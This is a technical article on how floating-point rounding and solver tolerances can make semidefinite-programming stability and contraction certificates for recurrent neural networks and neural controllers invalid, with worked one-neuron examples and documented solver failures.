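# Numerical soundness of semidefinite-programming stability certificates

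## Stability certificates as matrix inequalities

A stability certificate is a set of numbers, usually the entries of a few matrices, that proves a dynamical system settles down instead of diverging or wandering for ever. The proof relies on a theorem that the system is stable if the matrices satisfy a certain inequality. Control engineers have long certified linear systems this way. Researchers now do the same for recurrent neural networks, whose output at one moment becomes part of their input at the next, and for neural networks that control machines. The matrices are usually found by a semidefinite-programming solver, a kind of optimisation software. The solver computes with rounded numbers and stops when the inequality holds approximately, but the theorem applies only if it holds exactly. A certificate is numerically sound if its matrices, as saved, satisfy the inequality exactly.

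### Networks, stability and contraction

A recurrent network keeps a state $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and updates it at each time step by

$$x^+ = \phi(Wx + Uu + b).$$

Here $x^+$ is the next state, $u$ is an outside input, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of biases, and the activation function $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately.

Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses the classical definition of stability. A system is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to the origin and trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay as close to it as one likes. For a network with changing inputs, contraction is more useful. A network contracts at rate $r < 1$ if, when two copies start from different states and receive the same inputs, each step multiplies the distance between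 their states by at most $r$. This distance is usually measured with the norm $\|x\|_P = \sqrt{x^\top P x}$, where the matrix $P$ weights some directions more heavily than others.

Under a constant input, a contracting network has exactly one equilibrium and converges to it exponentially fast from any initial state. Boundedness is a much weaker property than contraction. The state of a recurrent network with sigmoid activations always stays in a bounded region but can still behave chaotically within it, as the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

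The matrix $P$ must be positive definite for $\|x\|_P$ to be a distance. A symmetric matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite, written $A \succeq 0$, if $z^\top A z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$, and positive definite, $A \succ 0$, if the inequality is strict for every $z \neq 0$. *Semidefinite optimization*, a chapter from the documentation of the commercial solver MOSEK, gives two conditions that are each equivalent to $A \succeq 0$: all eigenvalues of $A$ are non-negative, and $A = V^\top V$ for some matrix $V$. A matrix is negative semidefinite, $A \preceq 0$, if $-A$ is positive semidefinite. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on some unknowns to be positive, or negative, semidefinite.

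### A contraction certificate, step by step

The certificate used from here on comes from Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, who write $Q$ and $\rho$ for what appears here as $L$ and $r$. It applies when the activation is slope-restricted between 0 and 1, meaning that

$$0 \le \frac{\phi(s)-\phi(t)}{s-t} \le 1 \quad \text{for all } s \ne t.$$

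ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify, some of them possibly after rescaling.

Suppose two copies of the network have states $x$ and $y$ and receive the same input, and let $\Delta x = x - y$. The arguments of $\phi$ in the two copies differ by $\Delta v = W\Delta x$, because the input and the bias cancel. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the outputs of $\phi$, which is also the difference between the next states.

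The slope condition enters now. In each coordinate, $\Delta\phi_i = d_i\,\Delta v_i$ for some number $d_i$ between 0 and 1. Nobody knows $d_i$, and it changes from step to step, but whatever it is,

$$\Delta\phi_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta\phi_i) = d_i(1-d_i)\,\Delta v_i^2 \ge 0.$$

Multiply this by $2\ell_i$ for any $\ell_i \ge 0$ and add up the coordinates. With $L$ the diagonal matrix of the multipliers $\ell_i$, the sum is

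$$2\,\Delta\phi^\top L\,(W\Delta x - \Delta\phi) \ge 0.$$

Contraction at rate $r$ is the statement that $\Delta\phi^\top P\,\Delta\phi - r^2 \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x \le 0$. To get it, stack $\Delta x$ and $\Delta\phi$ into one vector $z$ and consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -r^2P & W^\top L \\ LW & P-2L \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$z^\top M z = \big(\Delta\phi^\top P\,\Delta\phi - r^2\Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x\big) + 2\,\Delta\phi^\top L\,(W\Delta x-\Delta\phi).$$

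If $M \preceq 0$, the left side is at most zero. The last term on the right is at least zero, so the bracket is at most zero, and the network contracts at rate $r$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_P$. Control theorists call this method of adding a multiple of a known inequality the S-procedure. *Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996) traces it back to at least 1944 in the Soviet literature.

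The matrix $L$ must be diagonal. Off-diagonal multipliers, which compare one neuron with another, are invalid for contraction even though all neurons share the same $\phi$. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) explains that this is because the numbers $d_i$ depend on each neuron's current input. Suppose one ReLU neuron's input moves from 1 to 2 while another's moves from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and by 0. The slope inequality for the difference between the two neurons would then be $(1-0)\big((1-1)-(1-0)\big) = -1 \ge 0$, which is false. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) also cites a published counterexample to full multiplier matrices.

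The multipliers are automatically positive when $P \succ 0$ and $M \preceq 0$. The lower right block of $M$ is then also negative semidefinite, so $2L \succeq P \succ 0$ and every $\ell_i$ is positive. Someone who receives $P$, a diagonal $L$ and $r < 1$ therefore only needs to check that $P \succ 0$ and $M \preceq 0$.

A network may contract even if no $P$ and $L$ satisfy $M \preceq 0$, because the inequality constrains every vector $z$, including pairs of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta\phi$ that the network never produces. Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every linear system with a ReLU network as its controller. Gokhale and colleagues note that certifying contraction for a whole class of activations involves $2^n$ matrix inequalities, while an LMI can be solved in polynomial time.

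For a given network and a fixed $r$, the matrix $M$ is linear in $P$ and $L$, so the search for them is an LMI problem. Repeating the search with smaller and smaller $r$ finds the best rate. If the designer wants to train a network that contracts, $W$ is also unknown, and the product $LW$ makes $M$ nonlinear in the unknowns. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, restores linearity by solving for $S = LW$. The designer must then recover the weights as $W = L^{-1}S$, and rounding makes the stored $W$ differ slightly from the one for which the solver satisfied the inequality. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses LMI constraints during training to enforce incremental input-to-state stability, a property related to contraction. Other designs, such as recurrent equilibrium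 networks, can build the inequality into the way they generate their weights.

### One neuron

The smallest example already shows where the numerical trouble starts. Let the network be $x^+ = \phi(wx)$ with a single weight $w \neq 0$. Multiplying $P$ and $L$ by the same positive number only rescales $M$, so one may set $P = 1$. Then $L$ is a number and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -r^2 & Lw \\ Lw & 1-2L \end{pmatrix}.$$

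A symmetric two-by-two matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries are at most zero and its determinant is at least zero. Here that means $L \ge \tfrac12$ and $r^2(2L-1) \ge L^2w^2$. At $L = \tfrac12$ the determinant condition fails, so $L$ exceeds $\tfrac12$ and

$$r^2 \ge w^2\,\frac{L^2}{2L-1}.$$

The fraction is smallest at $L = 1$, where it equals 1, so the best rate is $r = |w|$. No other method could improve on this rate, because ReLU has slope 1 on positive numbers and tanh has slope 1 at zero.

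At this best rate the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -w^2 & w \\ w & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant zero and eigenvalues 0 and $-(1+w^2)$. It is singular. The margin of the certificate, the distance of its eigenvalue nearest zero from zero, is nil, and an error of any size in the wrong direction makes the certificate false. Weaker claims have room. For $w = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, a claimed rate of 0.51 leaves a margin of about 0.008, a claimed rate of 0.6 leaves about 0.086, and the bare claim that distances do not grow, $r = 1$, leaves 0.5.

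The same thing happens in networks of any size. If $M$ were strictly negative definite at some rate $r$, one could lower $r$ slightly, keep $P$ and $L$, and still have $M \preceq 0$, so $r$ would not be the smallest certifiable rate. A user who asks the solver for the smallest rate is therefore asking for a singular $M$, which leaves the certificate no margin.

### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program (SDP) adds an objective to an LMI. In the notation of Vandenberghe and Boyd, it minimises $c^\top x$ over vectors $x$ subject to

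$$F_0 + x_1F_1 + \dots + x_mF_m \succeq 0,$$

where the $F_i$ are given symmetric matrices. They call this the primal problem. Its dual has a matrix $Z$ as its unknown and maximises $-\mathrm{tr}(F_0Z)$ subject to

$$\mathrm{tr}(F_iZ) = c_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m, \qquad Z \succeq 0,$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Other authors swap the two names, so it is safer to speak of the inequality form and the equality form. One can also rewrite a single problem from one form into the other by introducing new variables, but this is different from duality, as the lecture notes *ECE285* (2024) stress. The dual is a separate problem, and its use is that it bounds the original. For any $x$ and $Z$ that meet their constraints,

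$$c^\top x + \mathrm{tr}(F_0Z) = \mathrm{tr}\big(F(x)Z\big) \ge 0,$$

where $F(x)$ is the matrix in the LMI, because the trace of a product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. Every feasible $Z$ thus gives a lower bound on the best possible objective. If at least one of the two problems is strictly feasible, meaning that it has a solution whose matrix is positive definite, the two optimal values coincide.

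The one-neuron problem fits this mould. Write $t$ for $r^2$ and minimise $t$ subject to

$$\begin{pmatrix} t & -Lw \\ -Lw & 2L-1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The dual maximises $Z_{22}$ subject to $Z_{11} = 1$, $Z_{22} = wZ_{12}$ and $Z \succeq 0$. Semidefiniteness requires $Z_{12}^2 \le Z_{22} = wZ_{12}$, so $Z_{12}$ lies between 0 and $w$, and the largest possible $Z_{22}$ is $w^2$. This gives a second proof that no certificate with $P = 1$ can establish a rate below $|w|$, and unlike the first, this proof is a matrix that one can check.

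Vandenberghe and Boyd observe that, as in the example, any feasible semidefinite program that attains its optimum has an optimal point on the boundary of the feasible set, where the matrix in the LMI is singular.

### Inequalities alone, or inequalities with equations

The recurrent certificate consists only of inequalities, as does a common certificate for neural controllers that Zhang and Xu (2023) start from in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*. In the latter, a feedforward network controls a linear system, and the unknowns are a positive definite $P$ and a vector of non-negative multipliers. One matrix inequality ensures that $x^\top Px$ decreases along trajectories, and others keep the ellipsoid $x^\top Px \le 1$ inside the region where the assumed bounds on the activations hold. Together, these inequalities guarantee that trajectories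 starting in the ellipsoid converge to the equilibrium.

When the conditions are all inequalities, it does not matter how a candidate was found. One forms the matrices from its values as they stand and tests them. If the test fails narrowly, one may adjust $P$ or the multipliers slightly and test again, since nearby values are equally admissible as candidates.

Sum-of-squares (SOS) certificates lack this freedom. Korda looks for a polynomial $V$ that is never negative and falls by at least $\|x\|^2$ at each step. The polynomial conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y-z) = 0$ describe the ReLU function $y = \max(z, 0)$ exactly. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, one writes it as a sum of squares $\beta(x)^\top G\,\beta(x)$, where $\beta(x)$ lists monomials such as $1, x, x^2$ and $G$ is positive semidefinite. Matching each coefficient on the two sides gives a linear equation for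 the entries of $G$, so the problem is an SDP in equality form.

A solver meets those equations only approximately. For example, let $p(x) = x^4 - (2+10^{-8})x^2 + 1$. The sum of squares $(x^2-1)^2$ has the same coefficients as $p$ except that of $x^2$, which differs by $10^{-8}$. A solver that tolerates errors of that size would accept the corresponding $G$ as proof that $p$ is never negative, yet $p(1) = -10^{-8}$. An eigenvalue test would not detect the error, because $G$ is exactly positive semidefinite and does prove that $(x^2-1)^2$ is never negative.

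Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, extend the method to recurrent controllers. They also define $V$ as a combination of sums of squares and known non-negative terms, so they need no separate equation to make $V$ non-negative, though the equations for the decrease of $V$ remain.

### Rounded numbers and exact claims

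Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of binary digits (53 in double precision) times a power of two. After each addition or multiplication, the machine rounds the result to a nearest representable number. Unless the result is too large or too small for the format, the relative error is at most the unit roundoff, about $1.1\times10^{-16}$ in double precision and $6\times10^{-8}$ in single precision. A long computation contains many of these small errors.

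Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true result always lies between them. If the interval computed for a quantity lies wholly above zero, this proves that the quantity is positive, but if the interval contains zero, the quantity may or may not be positive.

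Here, a certificate is sound if the stated inequality holds exactly for the stored weights. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the entries of $M$, computed without rounding from the stored $W$, $P$, $L$ and $r$, are also fractions. The question of whether $M$ is negative semidefinite therefore has a definite answer.

The stored weights can differ from the printed ones. In exact decimal arithmetic, the one-neuron network with $w = 0.1$ has the valid certificate $L = 1$, $r^2 = 0.01$, but neither decimal has an exact binary form. In double precision the stored $w$ is slightly above 0.1, and its exact square exceeds 0.01 by about $1.1\times10^{-18}$, while the stored $r^2$ exceeds 0.01 by only $2\times10^{-19}$. So $r^2 < w^2$, and the certificate is false for the stored numbers. Interval arithmetic in double precision places $r^2 - w^2$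 between about $-1.7\times10^{-18}$ and 0, which is too wide to show whether the certificate holds. The error is harmless here because the true rate exceeds the claimed one by only roughly $5\times10^{-18}$ and remains far below 1. With $r^2 = 0.0101$ the interval lies above zero, which proves the certificate valid.

Soundness in this sense concerns the network as a mathematical map with fixed weights and does not cover rounding while the network runs. It also assumes that the inequality implies the claim, which no numerical check can establish. Detailleur and colleagues give the example of the system $x^+ = 2x$, which is unstable, yet $V(x) = \tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$ is never negative and falls by more than $x^2$ at every step from a non-zero state with $|x| \le \tfrac12$. Every inequality holds exactly and with a margin, but $V$ has a local maximum at the origin, so it falls as the state moves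 away. For a local claim, one must also show that some level set of $V$ around the origin, the points where $V$ stays below a chosen value, lies inside the region where the decrease holds. Existing implementations solve a second SDP to find such a set.

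## What a semidefinite solver returns

Many solvers, including MOSEK, use a primal-dual interior-point method, which solves the inequality form and its dual together. The method approaches the optimum from inside the semidefinite cone, and the optimum usually lies on the cone's boundary.

### The interior-point iteration

The method first splits the LMI into an equation and a cone constraint by introducing a slack matrix $S$:

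$$F(x) = S, \qquad S \succeq 0.$$

This does not change the problem mathematically, but the solver treats $S$ as an unknown separate from $x$, so the computed values of $S$ and $x$ may not exactly satisfy the relation between them.

To keep $S$ away from the boundary, the method adds a barrier to the objective, the term $-\mu\log\det S$ with $\mu > 0$, which grows without limit as $S$ approaches a singular matrix. It then minimises $c^\top x - \mu\log\det F(x)$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $x_i$ to zero gives $c_i = \mu\,\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1}F_i)$. With $Z = \mu S^{-1}$, the conditions for a minimum become

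$$F(x) = S, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(F_iZ) = c_i, \qquad SZ = \mu I, \qquad S \succ 0,\ Z \succ 0.$$

The second condition is the constraint of the dual problem, so $Z$ is dual feasible. If $\mu$ were zero, these would be the optimality conditions of the original pair of problems. A positive $\mu$ perturbs them. The duality gap, the difference between the two objectives, is then $\mathrm{tr}(SZ) = N\mu$, where $N$ is the number of rows of $S$. As $\mu$ falls, the solutions approach the optimum along a curve called the central path.

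For the one-neuron problem the path has a simple description. With $P = 1$ and $t = r^2$, the conditions reduce to $t = Lw^2$ and $w^2L(L-1) = \mu(2L-1)$, so for small $\mu$

$$L \approx 1 + \mu/w^2, \qquad t \approx w^2 + \mu.$$

The claimed rate is slightly worse than the best one, and the certificate is valid. Its margin is about $\mu/(1+w^2)$. For $w = 0.5$ and $\mu = 10^{-8}$, this is $8\times10^{-9}$.

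A solver follows the path only roughly, by Newton's method. From the current $x$, $S$ and $Z$ it looks for changes that would satisfy the conditions for a smaller $\mu$, and it drops the product $\Delta S\,\Delta Z$ to make the system linear:

$$\sum_i \Delta x_iF_i - \Delta S = S - F(x), \qquad \mathrm{tr}(F_i\Delta Z) = c_i - \mathrm{tr}(F_iZ),$$

$$S\,\Delta Z + \Delta S\,Z = \sigma\mu I - SZ.$$

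The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far down the path to aim. Practical solvers rescale the last equation first so that the changes come out symmetric. *Clarabel* (Goulart and Chen, 2024) describes an open-source solver that computes two directions in each iteration from one matrix factorisation. The first direction aims at $\mu = 0$. If it permits a step of length $\alpha$ before the iterate hits the boundary of the cone, the solver sets $\sigma = (1-\alpha)^3$, so a longer step gives a smaller $\sigma$ and a target further down the path. The second direction uses this $\sigma$ and corrects for the neglected product.

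The solver then picks a step length $\alpha$ that keeps $S + \alpha\Delta S$ and $Z + \alpha\Delta Z$ positive definite. Clarabel caps $\alpha$ at 0.99 by default. The equation $F(x) = S$ is linear, so a full step would satisfy it exactly, apart from rounding error, but a step of length $\alpha$ removes only the fraction $\alpha$ of the error. Rounding adds to the remaining error, because near the optimum some eigenvalues of $S$ and $Z$ are tiny while others are not, which makes the linear system ill-conditioned. Clarabel adds a small constant to the diagonal of that system to stabilise the factorisation and then refines the result. The residuals in the iteration log should fall steadily but may stall at a low level because of rounding, as MOSEK's *Conic Optimization* warns.

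### Why the slack can pass and the inequality fail

At every iteration $S$ is positive definite, because the step length keeps it so. The theorem behind the certificate, however, concerns $F(x)$, and

$$F(x) = S + R,$$

where $R$ is the residual. Adding $R$ to $S$ moves each eigenvalue by at most $\|R\|$, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $R$. If $\|R\|$ is no larger than the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, the inequality holds at the returned $x$. Otherwise it may fail. A user who saves $P$ and the multipliers keeps $x$ and discards $S$, the matrix whose definiteness the solver had ensured.

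Solvers of the common homogeneous type, which solve the problem and test for infeasibility in the same iteration, still have a residual when $S$ becomes nearly singular. Goulart and Chen define their central path so that the residuals equal $\mu$ times their initial values. In the one-neuron problem the margin of $S$ is also proportional to $\mu$, so the residual and the margin shrink together, and the constants determine whether $F(x)$ ends up inside the cone or just outside. MOSEK's optimiser also approaches feasibility and optimality at the same rate, so if it stops early, neither the primal nor the dual solution is likely to be feasible, according to its documentation.

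A small residual is most likely to invalidate the certificate when the user minimises a quantity such as the contraction rate, because this pushes $S$ to the boundary of the semidefinite cone. If the user fixes the rate well above its minimum and sets no objective, $S$ can stay well inside the cone, and a residual of $10^{-8}$ does not invalidate the certificate.

### Stopping tests and tolerances

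The solver stops when the residuals and the duality gap are small enough. Applied to an LMI, MOSEK's feasibility test is

$$\|F(x)-S\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,(1+\|F_0\|_\infty),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. It applies a similar test to the equations for $Z$, and compares the gap with $\varepsilon$ times the size of the objective, or with $\varepsilon$ itself if the objective is smaller than 1. Clarabel's test has the bound $\varepsilon\max\{1,\ \|F_0\|_\infty+\|x\|+\|S\|\}$ instead. Both tests are relative for large numbers and absolute for small ones.

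MOSEK and Clarabel both have a default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, according to MOSEK's *Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)* and Clarabel's documentation. SCS, a widely used open-source solver of another type, has a much looser default of $10^{-4}$, according to CRAN's *Package 'scs'*, the manual for its R interface. Lasserre and Magron (2018) ran the older interior-point solver SDPA at $10^{-7}$ for the experiments in *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization*.

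| Solver | Method | Default tolerance | Absolute or relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEK | interior-point | $10^{-8}$ | relative to 1 plus the largest entry of the data |
| Clarabel | interior-point | $10^{-8}$ | relative to data and unknowns, absolute if these are small |
| SCS | first-order | $10^{-4}$ | one absolute and one relative tolerance, both $10^{-4}$ |
| SDPA | interior-point | $10^{-7}$ | roughly an absolute error per equation, in Lasserre and Magron's model |

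A returned answer can have larger errors than these defaults allow. If MOSEK stalls, it multiplies all tolerances by 1000 and repeats the test, and if the solution passes at $10^{-5}$, MOSEK still declares it optimal. Clarabel has a similar fallback, with tolerances of $10^{-4}$ for feasibility and $5\times10^{-5}$ for the gap. MOSEK also treats entries of a symmetric data matrix below $10^{-12}$ as zero, and it may shift a bound by up to $10^{-6}$ before the iteration starts if this removes an infeasibility. Modelling software that calls a solver may set its own tolerances. The exact definition of the tolerance in the commercial solver COPT is not public, according to *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method for Large-Scale Conic Programs* (2025).

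A tolerance of $10^{-8}$ can also allow eigenvalue errors much larger than $10^{-8}$. MOSEK bounds the entries of the residual, but definiteness depends on eigenvalues, and an $N\times N$ matrix with entries of size $\varepsilon$ can have an eigenvalue as large as $N\varepsilon$. For a network with 1000 neurons, $M$ has 2000 rows, so a residual within the tolerance could shift an eigenvalue by $2\times10^{-5}$.

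The other reason is scale. The useless choice $P = L = 0$ satisfies $M \preceq 0$, and unless the problem fixes the scale of $P$ and $L$, the solver may return a $P$ with entries around $10^{-9}$. An error of $10^{-9}$ is then as large as the certificate and still passes the test. Requiring $P \succeq I$ prevents this. Clarabel's bound also grows with the norm of the unknowns, so if that norm is $10^4$, the residual may reach $10^{-4}$.

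Setting a smaller $\varepsilon$ seldom helps, because MOSEK's developers chose defaults that are already close to the best accuracy the solver can achieve on most practical problems.

### First-order and GPU solvers

An interior-point iteration factorises a large matrix, which takes too much computation for big networks. First-order methods avoid most of this computation. SCS alternates between solving the linear equations and projecting onto the cone. The projection restores $S \succeq 0$ by computing the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix and replacing the negative ones with zero. All its iterates therefore satisfy the cone constraints, and the error is in the linear residuals, as *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method* points out.

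This is a problem for a certificate because, whenever the projection has removed a negative eigenvalue, $S$ has an eigenvalue of exactly zero and no margin to absorb $R$. The residual is also larger than with Newton's method, which uses curvature and gains accuracy quickly near a solution. A first-order method instead takes many steps that each take little computation but improve the answer less and less. Goulart and Chen describe SCS's family of methods as prone to poor convergence at high precision. The original SCS paper, *Operator Splitting for Conic Optimization via Homogeneous Self-Dual Embedding*, acknowledges that the method trades accuracy for scale.

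GPU solvers often have this problem too, because many of them are first-order methods, whose matrix-vector products suit the hardware. CuClarabel, a GPU version of Clarabel, avoids it because it is an interior-point solver and keeps its iterates inside the cone. Single precision, which is faster on many GPUs, makes the problem worse because its unit roundoff of $6\times10^{-8}$ exceeds the usual tolerance. Clarabel's documentation recommends relaxed tolerances for 32-bit numbers. Even in linear programming, where the cone is much simpler, the stopping conditions of the first-order solver PDLP can lead to a misleading claim of optimality, according to HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality*.

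### A false certificate for one neuron

Take the network $x^+ = \tanh(wx)$ with $w = 1 + 10^{-9}$ and the claim that distances never grow, $r = 1$. The candidate $P = L = 1$ gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & w \\ w & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $w - 1 = 10^{-9}$ and $-(1+w)$. The larger one should be at most zero. A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ can nevertheless report success. The slack $S = -M + 2\times10^{-9}I$ is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue $10^{-9}$, and the residual is $2\times10^{-9}$ in each diagonal entry. If there is no objective, a $Z$ close to zero passes the remaining tests.

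The claim is false. The slope of $\tanh(wx)$ at the origin is $w > 1$, so small non-zero states move away from the origin. Expanding $\tanh$ to third order gives two further solutions of $x = \tanh(wx)$, near $\pm\sqrt{3\times10^{-9}}$, or $\pm5.5\times10^{-5}$. Both are stable, and every trajectory from a non-zero state converges to one of them. The same $M$ would also certify the ReLU network $x^+ = \max(wx, 0)$, in which positive states grow without bound.

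No other $P$ and $L$ would have worked, since the best possible rate is $|w|$. For the dual matrix that proved this bound, divided by $w$,

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1/w & 1 \\ 1 & w \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

the trace $\mathrm{tr}(-MZ)$ equals $1/w - w \approx -2\times10^{-9}$ whatever the value of $L$ (with $P = 1$), and this would be impossible if $-M$ were positive semidefinite. But a solver can hardly recognise such a proof. MOSEK declares a problem infeasible only if the equations for $Z$ hold to within $10^{-12}$ times this number, about $2\times10^{-21}$, and a single rounding error on numbers near 1 is about $10^{-16}$. So the tests make it easy to accept the false certificate and nearly impossible to refute it.

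Setting $r = 1 - 10^{-9}$ in the example can lead to a false claim of contraction. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is still only about $2\times10^{-9}$, but the network is not contracting, because it has three equilibria and a contracting network has only one.

The error has little practical importance here. A state near the origin needs about 700 million steps to double, and it then settles within $10^{-4}$ of the origin, the limit implied by the certificate. However, the displacement grows with the square root of the error. If $w = 1+\varepsilon$, the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is $\varepsilon$ and the extra equilibria lie near $\pm\sqrt{3\varepsilon}$. The displacement is therefore about 0.005 at MOSEK's fallback tolerance of $10^{-5}$ and 0.017 at the SCS default of $10^{-4}$. For the ReLU network, the displacement is unbounded.

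False certificates have also been published. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, discusses a degree-six polynomial, found by numerical optimisation, that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 as an invariant of a small program. The set where the polynomial is non-negative was supposed to contain the program's initial states, with no program step leading out of the set. Roux found that the polynomial is not an invariant. Besides inexact stopping and rounding, Roux lists ill-conditioning and a lack of strict feasibility as reasons solvers give approximate answers, and notes that they can return wrong results without a warning.

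### An infeasible problem solved without a warning

Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, constructed a problem small enough to solve by hand and gave it to SDPT3, another interior-point solver. The unknown is a three-by-three matrix $X \succeq 0$, and the linear equations force it to have the form

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} \epsilon & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & X_{22} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & X_{33} \end{pmatrix}.$$

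The problem is to minimise $-1 + \delta(X_{22}+X_{33})$. Semidefiniteness requires $\epsilon X_{22} \ge 1$. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are positive, the minimum is $-1+\delta/\epsilon$, attained at $X_{22} = 1/\epsilon$ and $X_{33} = 0$. If $\epsilon \le 0$, no feasible $X$ exists. If $\delta < 0$, the dual is infeasible.

SDPT3 was run with its default settings, and rigorous bounds on the optimal value were then computed from its output using interval arithmetic. The exact values in the table follow from the formula.

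| $\epsilon$ | $\delta$ | Exact optimum | SDPT3 primal | SDPT3 dual | Rigorous lower bound | Rigorous upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $0$ | infeasible | −1.0004 | −0.99355 | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0 | −0.99184 | −0.98372 | −0.98373 | $\infty$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ | −0.9999 | −1.0007 | −1.0027 | −1.0061 | −0.99965 |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 9 | 8.9004 | 8.9990 | 8.9990 | 9.3353 |
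| $-10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | infeasible | 28.228 | 142.86 | 142.86 | $\infty$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $-10^{-4}$ | unbounded below | −5.9323 | −1.0361 | $-\infty$ | −5.9324 |

SDPT3 ended normally, with no warning, in the first five cases, two of which have no feasible solution. In the sixth, it returned a code indicating primal infeasibility, although the primal problem is feasible and the dual is infeasible. By weak duality, the dual value cannot exceed the primal value, but it does in five of the six rows. The second row is perhaps the most instructive, because the problem is strictly feasible with optimum 0, but both of SDPT3's values are close to −1.

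The error is this large because the optimal value, $-1+\delta/\epsilon$, is very sensitive to $\epsilon$. Its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is $-\delta/\epsilon^2$, which is $-10^8$ in the second row, so a residual of $10^{-8}$ in the equation $X_{11} = \epsilon$ can change the optimal value by order 1. SDPT3's primal value, −0.99184, is the exact optimum for $\epsilon \approx 1.2\times10^{-6}$, which differs from the original $\epsilon$ by about one millionth.

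The rigorous bounds are correct in every row but not always informative. In the second row, the upper bound is infinite although a solution exists. A user can still see from an infinite bound that something is wrong, whereas SDPT3's normal termination gave no sign of it. Jansson and colleagues conclude that the usual stopping tests are unsuitable for ill-conditioned or ill-posed problems.

### Solver error as a change of problem

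The second row suggests a more favourable reading, in which the solver has found a good solution to a slightly different problem. Lasserre and Magron develop this idea for polynomial optimisation, where some wrong answers are oddly useful. Their main example is the Motzkin polynomial,

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{27} + x^2y^2(x^2+y^2-1).$$

The minimum of $f$ is 0, at the four points where $x$ and $y$ are both $\pm1/\sqrt3$. A lower bound is the largest $\lambda$ for which $f - \lambda$ is a sum of squares. But $f - \lambda$ is not a sum of squares for any $\lambda$, however negative, so in exact arithmetic this method gives no bound. Yet when Lasserre and Magron ran SDPA with polynomials of degree up to 16, it returned a bound of $-1.81\times10^{-4}$ and, with a standard extraction procedure, all four minimisers. A version of SDPA with much higher precision and a tolerance of $10^{-30}$ returned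 a bound of $-18.3$ and no minimisers.

The residuals explain this. The sum of squares from the double-precision run differed from $f - \lambda$ by a polynomial with coefficients below $10^{-8}$, and adding small multiples of even powers to a non-negative polynomial can turn it into a sum of squares. As a check, such terms were added to $f$ itself, with coefficient $10^{-8}$, and the new problem was solved in high precision. The solver again returned the four minimisers.

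Their general model replaces each equation $\mathrm{tr}(F_iZ) = c_i$ by $|\mathrm{tr}(F_iZ)-c_i| \le \varepsilon$ and assumes that the solver is otherwise exact. The solver is then free to choose the costs $\tilde c$ within $\varepsilon$ of the given $c$, and it chooses those that make the minimum as large as possible. If the LMI is strictly feasible, the result is the same as solving

$$\min_x\ c^\top x + \varepsilon\sum_i|x_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x) \succeq 0.$$

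This is a robust optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the $x$ with the best worst-case outcome over the given range of costs. A user who distrusted the costs might have posed it deliberately.

The penalty on large $x$ also explains some of the errors. Lasserre and Magron minimised a polynomial in one variable with a global minimum of 0 at $x = 100$ and a local minimum of 0.001 at $x = 1$. SDPA returned $x = 0.9999$, close to the local minimum. The perturbed problem puts a small weight on high powers of $x$, so the penalty is large at $x = 100$ and negligible at $x = 1$. With a tolerance of $10^{-30}$, the solver returned $x = 99.16$.

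This account conflicts with that of Jansson and colleagues, who infer from the broken weak duality that SDPT3's answers are not exact solutions of any slightly perturbed problem. The inference seems too strong. For any $x$ and $Z$,

$$c^\top x + \mathrm{tr}(F_0Z) = \mathrm{tr}\big(F(x)Z\big) + \sum_i x_i\big(c_i-\mathrm{tr}(F_iZ)\big).$$

Even if $F(x)$ and $Z$ are both positive semidefinite, the last sum can be as low as $-\varepsilon\sum_i|x_i|$, so when the unknowns are large, tiny residuals can cause a noticeable violation of weak duality. With the perturbed costs $\tilde c_i = \mathrm{tr}(F_iZ)$, the sum is zero and weak duality holds again.

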